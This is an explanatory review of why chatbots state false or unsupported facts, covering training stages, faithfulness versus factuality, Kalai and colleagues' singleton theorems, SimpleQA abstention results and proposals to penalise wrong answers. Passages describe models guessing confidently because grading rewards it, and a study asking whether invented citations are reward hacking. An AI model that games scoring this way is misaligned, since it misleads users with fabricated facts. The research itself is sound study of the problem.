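# Why conversational language models make up facts, and how changed training and multi-step checking reduce it

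## What it means for a chatbot to make up a fact

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that replies to people in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Chatbots sometimes state things that are false, or that the documents in front of them do not support, in the same fluent, confident prose as everything else. Researchers call such a statement a *hallucination*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a typical example. Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation, and it gave three different titles, all wrong.

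### How a chatbot learns, and how it writes

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages (Huang, Yu and colleagues, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2024).

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next word at each point in an enormous body of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason this way, but nobody labels the sentences true or false.

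A pretrained model continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers address this with *fine-tuning*, in which they train the model further on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request or a conversation with a good reply.

The last stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the version Huang and colleagues describe, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A separate "preference model" learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the scores. What people prefer only partly overlaps with what is true.

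After all this training the chatbot still writes one word at a time. (Strictly it writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The conversation so far goes in, and a probability for every possible next word comes out. A *decoding* rule picks one of them: the simplest rule always takes the most probable word, while others draw at random and favour the probable ones. The chosen word joins the text and the cycle starts again. If x is the conversation and w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the words of the reply, then the probability of the whole reply is

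P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × P(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) × …

where each term reads "the probability of this word, given everything before it". Nothing in the cycle looks anything up. A correct date and an invented one come out of the same calculation, and on the page they look alike. Developers can attach a search engine or a database, but what these find simply becomes more text for the model to continue from.

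### The Roald Dahl example

Much of the earlier work on hallucination in chatbots studied *knowledge-grounded dialogue*, in which the model receives a text or a set of facts and must base its reply on them. This setting appeals to researchers because a judge can spot errors fairly easily by comparing the reply with the text or facts.

The facts often come from a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl). The triples form a network in which each subject or object is a dot and each relation is an arrow. Researchers measure distance in this network by counting arrows, or "hops". The facts within one hop of Roald Dahl are those that mention him directly.

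In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small pretrained model, on OpenDialKG, a collection of English conversations about films, music, sport and books. Pairs of crowd workers produced the conversations. One opened with a particular person or work, and the other could reply with facts one or two hops away in a graph of about 1.2 million triples. Each training example combined the conversation so far, the relevant triples and the human's reply, and the model learned to predict the reply word by word.

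In one test conversation, a speaker asks about the book *The Witches*, and the other speaker answers that Roald Dahl wrote it, along with *The Champion of the World*. For the next turn, GPT-2 had two triples to use, one naming Dahl as the author of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and the other giving that book's genre as fantasy. Its reply agreed about Dahl and added that he "also wrote The Time Machine and The Invisible Man". H. G. Wells wrote both books. The sentence is grammatical and on topic, and replacing the two titles was enough to correct it.

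This is an *extrinsic hallucination*, in which the reply adds something absent from the source. Dziri and colleagues define it as a reply containing a new span of text that matches no valid triple in the part of the graph around the current topic. A single such span makes the reply an extrinsic hallucination, even if the rest is sound.

An *intrinsic hallucination* states a wrong relation between things that are in the source. For example, the triple (Crescendo, written by, Becca Fitzpatrick) links a novel to its author. The sentence "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo" mentions only that novel and author, but reverses their relation. Dziri and colleagues created this error deliberately, swapping author and title to train an error detector. The errors that models produce unprompted are less absurd. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and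 colleagues, 2020), which inspired Dziri and colleagues' two categories, includes an example based on a news article about the race for London mayor. The article mentions the office of mayor and Sadiq Khan as a candidate. One summarising system combined these and called Khan a "former London mayor".

In the GPT-2 study, extrinsic errors were much more common than intrinsic ones. When the model always chose its most probable word, human judges found purely extrinsic hallucinations in about 18% of replies and purely intrinsic ones in 2%. Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, repeated this classification with eight finer categories. Under the same decoding rule, about half of the hallucinations were extrinsic errors in which the wrong name closely resembled the right one. Such an error, like Wells in place of Dahl, is hard to catch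 without already knowing the answer.

### True, or true to the source

The judges in the GPT-2 study only had to see that the triples did not credit *The Time Machine* to Dahl; they did not need to know who wrote it. They were judging *faithfulness*, which is whether a reply agrees with the source the model received, whether or not that source is true. *Factuality* is whether a reply agrees with the world. The Dahl reply fails on both counts, which makes the distinction easy to miss.

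An output can be true but unsupported by its source, or faithful to a source that is false. The London article never says which year the election is in, yet one system's summary mentioned the "2016 London mayoral election". The year was right, but the system can only have drawn it from its earlier training. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place *according to the document*, "Mars" is the faithful answer. "Paris" is true, but Bang and colleagues count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the source.

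| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Source supports it** | Source: a triple naming Dahl as author of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. Reply: Dahl wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. | Source: a document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Reply: the games took place on Mars. |
| **Source does not support it** | Source: an article on the London mayoral race that gives no year. Reply: the election is in 2016. | Source: the same triple about Dahl. Reply: Dahl wrote *The Time Machine*. |

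Some of what a model adds to its source is true, and how much this matters depends on the model. Maynez and colleagues had people check summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, meaning content absent from the source, were false. At that time, "absent from the source" was therefore a decent proxy for "wrong". But the pretrained systems already had the largest share of true additions, and present-day models are trained on far more text, so there is little reason to expect the 90% figure to hold for them. Whether a true addition is a fault depends on the job. Maynez and colleagues accepted true additions in news summaries, but noted that their field had not agreed on the point. A lawyer who wants to know what a contract says would presumably be less willing to accept them.

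Dialogue research from 2021 to 2023 mostly measured faithfulness, while tests of today's chatbots mostly measure factuality by asking a question without supplying a source and comparing the answer with a key. Percentages from the two kinds of test therefore can't be compared as though they tracked progress on a single problem. For example, if a reply mentions that Dahl wrote *Matilda* but the triples given to the model do not include that book, a faithfulness test marks the reply as a hallucination, while a factuality test marks it correct. The unit of counting differs too, since the dialogue studies count replies that contain any unsupported span, while question tests count questions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can get better at faithful summaries while getting worse at factual accuracy.

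### Right, wrong and no answer

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know". The judges in the GPT-2 study similarly labelled non-committal replies "generic", separate from faithful and hallucinated ones. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, also grades answers as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the ideal model gives as many correct answers as possible while keeping wrong ones to a minimum.

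Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two of its 2025 models show how much this can hide.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When o4-mini answered a question, it was correct about one time in four (24 out of 99), while gpt-5-thinking-mini was correct nearly half the time (22 out of 48). Both rates are poor, and later models need their own figures. Accuracy, the figure usually reported, ranks o4-mini higher even though gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better choice for anyone worried about made-up facts.

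The error rate alone is also misleading. A model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. So a claim that a method "reduces hallucination" is hard to assess without knowing how many correct answers the model stopped giving as a result.

### The quarrel over the word

"Hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception with no outside stimulus. Many researchers dislike the term because a language model that gets a book's author wrong is not perceiving anything, but it is now too entrenched to dislodge. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a philosophical objection that the model produces text without regard for truth, rather than misperceiving it. Some prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with false stories and no intent to deceive.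 *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) rejects even the phrase "make up facts", because it credits software with something only people do. That warning is fair, and the phrase works only as shorthand for false or unsupported output, with no intention to invent implied.

The lack of an agreed definition is a bigger practical problem. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) records the older standard, under which a hallucination is text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", without reference to a source. Bang and colleagues compare a reply with both the model's input and its training data, and call it an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September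 2023 is out of date, but has not hallucinated, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics.

Because definitions of hallucination vary, Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who reports a hallucination rate should state what counts as the truth for the task, how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a model is given a text saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call that reply a hallucination, but one who studies general question answering would not. This proposal seems more promising than waiting for everyone to adopt one definition, though it depends on researchers stating their assumptions.

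Researchers have mostly not distinguished hallucination from expressed uncertainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, which would exclude a reply of "I don't know". Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. When Kim and colleagues re-tested recent hallucination methods on two language models, the detectors flagged admissions of uncertainty more often than confident errors.

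## Why predicting text and grading answers both favour guessing

A chatbot that lacks a fact often guesses instead of abstaining. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

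Their explanation, which OpenAI released as a preprint in September 2025 and *Nature* published in April 2026, has two parts. Pretraining makes some false statements likely even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could remove them, but developers compare models mainly by accuracy, which gives a guess some chance of earning a point and "I don't know" none.

### From writing statements to judging them

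The first part rests on comparing writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is in a sense harder, because a writer has to avoid every invalid statement at once. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using the language model itself as a judge and proving that a model that judges badly must also write errors.

A finite set of plausible texts can be split into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. Let p be the probability distribution of the text that the model learns from. We assume this text contains no errors, so p gives every text in E a probability of zero. Let p̂ be the distribution of what the model writes after pretraining. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

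The judging task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors drawn at random from E, each equally likely. To use the model as a judge, look up the probability it gives to a text and compare that with 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Above this threshold the verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of examples on which the verdict is wrong. Theorem 1 then holds for any language model:

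err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The second, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts that the model rates above the threshold, δ is the gap between p̂(T), how often the model writes such texts, and p(T), how often they occur in its training text.

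The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold is wrongly judged valid and makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task. The model writes that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. Below the threshold, the misjudged texts are the valid ones. Suppose they make up a share q of the training distribution, and so q/2 of the judging task. The total probability that the model writes a text below the threshold must then be within δ of q. Valid texts account for only a little of this probability, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must come from errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

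A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the only texts are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the model, having never seen the right one, gives each date a probability of 1/365. Every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all and is wrong on the valid half of the task. With err_iiv at ½ and δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The true error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

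All this matters only if δ is small, and pretraining should make it small. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, a "loss" that is large when the model gave a low probability to text that occurred. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all texts in T by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities so that they total 1. They show that δ is exactly the size of the slope of the loss at s = 1. If δ is not zero, slightly raising or lowering s would reduce the loss, so training can still easily improve the model. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

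Calibration in this sense describes how closely the model imitates text, not whether it abstains when it should. Suppose the training text answers some question with probability α and otherwise has "I don't know", which counts as valid. A model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error, but it imitates the text badly. Its δ is exactly α, which is just enough to cancel the rest of the bound. So a model can avoid errors on facts it never learned, but only by departing from the imitation that pretraining aims for.

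### Facts that appear once

The judging task is easy for some kinds of text. A model that has learned spelling patterns can tell good spelling from bad in words it has rarely seen. It can't judge birthdays this way, because they follow no pattern. Theorem 3 covers such "arbitrary facts", where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the other answers.

The training data consists of N examples, each pairing a question with its answer or with "I don't know". A *singleton* is a question that the data answers exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

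err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and δ is the miscalibration from before.

The share of training examples that are singletons estimates how much is missing from the data. If one example is removed from the training set at random, the chance that no remaining example answers the same question equals that share. The next question from outside the set should have roughly the same chance of being new. Alan Turing devised this estimate, which is called the Good–Turing estimator after him and I. J. Good. The training data contains no information about the answer to a new question, so the trained model cannot depend on that answer. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore treats such answers as if chance picked them after training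 ended. Averaged over these questions, the judge then does no better than a coin toss, so it misjudges about half of what is missing. The factor of 2 in Theorem 1 doubles that half to recover the full missing share.

If, hypothetically, 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the exact formula puts a pretrained model's minimum error rate on birthdays below 20%, by an amount that depends on how much data there is. The popular version of the result leaves out this correction and puts the minimum at 20%. With perfect calibration (δ = 0), the exact formula gives the following:

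| Training examples (N) | Subtracted for 364 wrong dates | Subtracted for sample size | Lower bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 0.5 points | 32.9 points | none |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | about 8% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | about 18% |

So the slogan is a good approximation only for very large collections of facts. The second half of Theorem 3 gives an upper bound on errors by showing that an efficient, calibrated learning method exists whose error rate is at most about 21% with a million examples and 20% with a hundred million. The method repeats every answer it has seen. On other questions it says "I don't know" as often as the training text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't fix the problem, because a calibrated model abstains on a question as often as the text does, whether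 or not the model has the answer.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a similar bound for a simpler setting with no questions and no abstentions. They called the singletons "monofacts". A typical example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the ones it writes. The simplest form of the earlier bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods from the singleton rate. For lunch posts this is negligible, because the possible false posts are practically endless. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so the bound is of no use when the singleton rate is 20%. The newer theorem subtracts only 2/364, so it remains useful for questions with a few hundred possible answers.

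### Capitals, book titles and letters

Nearly every national capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate and the lower bound on errors are both close to zero. A low bound does not guarantee accuracy, since a bad model could still get capitals wrong. But repetition also gives models many chances to learn the answers, and in practice they rarely miss them.

Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, although by the same reasoning they should be rare. Few publications are singletons, since even a paper that nobody cites tends to turn up on its author's web page, on a CV and in several indexes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is a poor fit for the job, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. Kalai and Vempala had pointed to limited capacity, since the model's adjustable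 numbers must hold everything else as well as the titles.

Poor fit can cause errors, and this is easy to prove for trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from only the two words before it. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Its prediction is based on "out of" in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart, and if both openings are equally common it must be wrong at least half the time. Counting letters is a more modern example. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

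For references, though, poor fit is only a conjecture, and newer evidence suggests that training after pretraining plays a large part. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested three families of openly available models, each at four stages from pretraining onwards, on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. On questions about obscure but real publications, the estimated chance that a reply contained an invented or misused citation rose from 4.8% straight after pretraining to 56.7% at the last stage.

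Much of that gap exists because pretrained models hardly cite. One of them, OLMo-2, gave a citation in 5% of its replies after pretraining and in 76% once training was complete. Comparing prompts gives better evidence, because the model stays the same. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the rate of bad citations rose from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models and fell from 9% to under 1% in the pretrained ones.

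Naboulsi asked whether later training rewards replies that look well sourced, even if the sources don't exist. If so, the rise across training stages should have been steepest for the obscure publications, but it was not. A model that has only learned to follow instructions would also produce two citations when asked for two. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

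### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Grading also favours guessing when a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability r of being right, giving it earns r points on average, while abstaining earns zero. The model should therefore answer whenever r is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Students reason the same way in exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers.

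To find out how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests behind some widely followed leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even WildBench may favour guessing, because its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations.

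Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This does not measure hallucination either, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

The survey shows how the tests work, but not that they made the models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores throughout their work, for instance to choose data, designs and finished models, so whatever raises the scores tends to be kept. This is plausible, but nobody in the study trained a model under two grading schemes and compared the results. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers also sometimes accept a lower score. For example, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though the earlier o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA.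 Leaderboards probably do push developers towards models that guess, but how strongly is unknown.

### What abstaining costs on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested the narrower claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a method that works. In February 2026 they ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on four models that were then among the best available. They used a deliberately simple method in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. The system gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

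The published table gives each system's accuracy and a second score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 and 0.43, so 28% of its answers were wrong. With the agreement check, it scored 0.61 and 0.52, so 9% were wrong. The same subtraction works for the other models, though rounding may shift the result by about a percentage point.

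| | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For most purposes this trade is worthwhile. GPT-5's correct answers fell by 7 points, while its wrong answers fell by 30. But every model's accuracy fell, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. The check also takes three model calls instead of one, and it cannot catch an error that the model repeats in the same way, which is presumably why Claude Opus 4.5 was still wrong on a fifth of the questions.

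### Putting the penalty in the question

The obvious fix is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, then an answer with probability r of being right has an expected score of r − (1 − r) × L. This is positive only when r is above L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9.

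No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. A wrong guess about an acronym is much less harmful than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" questions, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. The model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high.

They repeated the SimpleQA experiment with the rule stated. The next table shows the scores with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, first when the model was not told about the penalty and then when the question included the equivalent rule.

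| | Rule unstated, one answer | Rule unstated, with check | Rule stated, one answer | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check now improves every model's score, whether or not the question states the penalty, and three of the four models gain more when it is unstated. So the check helps because of the penalty itself. Stating the penalty separately improves the models' plain answers. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 simply because the question now included the rule.

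Open rubrics also raised accuracy by one or two points when errors carried no penalty. Abstaining makes no sense under that rule, so Kalai and colleagues changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining when they disagreed. The accuracy gain from this revised method is unsurprising and provides little evidence about abstention.

Stating the rule does help to separate what a model can answer from how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA again. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions and wrong on 20.8%, while o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. Told to make their best guess, they were right on 21.8% and 20.2%. The cautious model had looked less knowledgeable only because it declined to guess. (Once told to guess, it was also wrong on 76.7% of the questions, almost as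 often as o4-mini.)

At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four of the larger models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Stating the penalty in the question helps, but even then these models badly overestimated their chances of being right.

A more basic limitation, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that people hardly ever attach a scoring rule to a question. A chatbot asked about a drug dose has to work out for itself that an error would be serious, and an open rubric does not test that. A model might learn to be careful only when it is shown a rule. The scheme also has just three outcomes, with no natural category for a useful hedged reply such as "I would guess 1982, but check". Developers could instead build error penalties into the rewards used in training, where users would never see them.

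### From pretrained models to finished chatbots

The theorems apply to calibrated models, and finished chatbots mostly aren't calibrated in the required sense. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its success rate after pretraining, but the match was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues consider some loss of calibration necessary, because a model that abstains when it should is no longer imitating its training text. So the singleton rate helps explain where false statements come from, but it doesn't set a minimum rate of false statements for ChatGPT or Claude.

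*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a different objection to the argument. It claims that rewards cannot explain guessing, because a language model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. The model only computes the next token, and incentives change the style of its output. This describes the mechanism accurately, but "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable. The difference in how often gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini abstain is more than stylistic for anyone relying on their answers.

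### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Some researchers go further and claim that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. The best-known proof, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The proof puts the models in one list and the possible questions in another. It then defines a world in which the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once in that world, and a refinement of the proof makes every model wrong infinitely often.

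The proof is sound, but it uses a world built to defeat the models, and errors on infinitely many questions can still be rare in practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem, then argues that with enough good training data, the questions that defeat a model can be so improbable that hardly anyone would ask them.

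The simpler reply is that a model can abstain. OpenAI describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also notes that "I don't know" would prevent many of the supposedly inevitable errors, but it argues that hallucination is inevitable in a different sense for models that must deal with an open-ended world.

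This reply works, but it limits how many correct answers a system can guarantee while making no errors. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, states that limit exactly. In a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, some sentences have a proof and others have a disproof. A classical theorem shows that no program can always halt, say yes to every sentence with a proof, and say no to every sentence with a disproof, whatever it does with the rest. A program that always halts and never errs must therefore abstain on some sentences that have a proof or disproof. Imamura claims no new mathematics and points out that the limit disappears for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. The result also doesn't measure how often any real chatbot errs.

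In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) pictures the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge, competing to shape the answer. When they all compete over the same fact, no way of combining their bids can meet four requirements at once: report the knowledge truthfully, add no unearned confidence, keep every relevant part involved, and give the best available answer. Despite the title, the result is conditional, and it concerns excess confidence rather than falsehood. Karpowicz says that a correct answer can show the same excess.

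These proofs show that a system that must answer every question will sometimes be wrong. They don't explain why a chatbot gets a particular birthday wrong when it could have said that it didn't know.

### Testing the singleton relation

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the pretraining theory most directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns controlled the singleton rate by changing how often records repeated. As the rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

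The figure at the top can be 50% rather than 100% without contradicting the bound, because the bound is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, and miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns also tried to work out exact coefficients, but these varied between kinds of model, so their results confirm only the direction of the relation.

They then fine-tuned four small language models (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies, and again fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations. The theory also implies that deliberately miscalibrating a model could reduce hallucinations, which they tested by repeating a few training examples many times. With the smallest T5 model and a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions held steady, whereas ordinary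 training would have kept improving it. With GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucinations, but early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

This is good support for the theory under the conditions it was designed for. But the models were small, the facts were neat and artificial, and the journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the reviewers, so a replication by people with no connection to the theory would be useful.

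There is less evidence from current models. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports on a test in which models, including GPT-5.2, had to supply the code for a medical concept in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. The models invented codes for concepts that were common in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries almost as often as for rare ones, with a correlation of just −0.04. This is only weak evidence against a theory based on rarity, because doctors write the names of diseases and not their catalogue numbers. A disease can therefore be common in hospital notes while its code hardly ever appears in a model's training text. A fair test would count the codes in that text.

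Removing singletons from the training data may reduce hallucinations, if singletons do cause them, but it may also reduce true discoveries. A true discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement that the training data does not contain. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA with given effects. They then counted how many proposals matched results from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more true discoveries. In their theory, if half of the plausible new candidates are true, a model that explores them should produce one falsehood for each discovery. This trade-off matters much more for a model meant to suggest hypotheses than for a chatbot that answers questions about birthdays.

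### Errors about facts the model can recall

The singleton theory concerns errors caused by missing knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) investigated how many errors occur when the model has the knowledge it needs. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists and a decisive fact that rules one out, and the model must name the other. A similar question might ask which major modern physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The strong association between relativity and Einstein may lead a model to give the wrong name. For every question, they also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist.

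They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, the errors almost vanished, and six of the eight set-ups made none.

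The top of that range, which belongs to Gemini, is less striking than it looks. Gemini got both separate questions right 98% of the time, so most of its few errors were bound to fall in that group. Missing knowledge still mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning erred on 6% of the pairs when it had both facts right and on 37% when it did not. But a large share of the errors seems to come from failing to use a fact that the model can recall, and a count of singletons would not predict those. Kalai and colleagues could attribute them to poor models, but that category is broad enough to include almost any error.

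Fame alone did not explain the errors either. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist by the traffic, length and links of their Wikipedia page, and every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. They suspect that more specific associations caused the errors, such as a link between a person and a particular prize or university, but they could not inspect the models or their training data. Their questions also forced a choice between two names, so the results don't show how many of these errors a model would have avoided if it could have said it wasn't sure.

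## How conversation data and fine-tuning add unsupported claims

Fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model to reply as people do in example conversations. If those people say things that their source does not support, the model learns to do the same. The examples may also contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, and to imitate those examples it must state things it has no basis for.

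### Human replies that go beyond their source

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) audited three English datasets widely used to train knowledge-grounded chatbots. Crowd workers wrote all the conversations in pairs. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a "wizard" sees a short Wikipedia snippet at each turn and tells an "apprentice" about the topic. In CMU-DoG, the pairs discuss a film with a section of Wikipedia to refer to. In TopicalChat, they draw on facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles. The workers had little incentive to keep to these sources.

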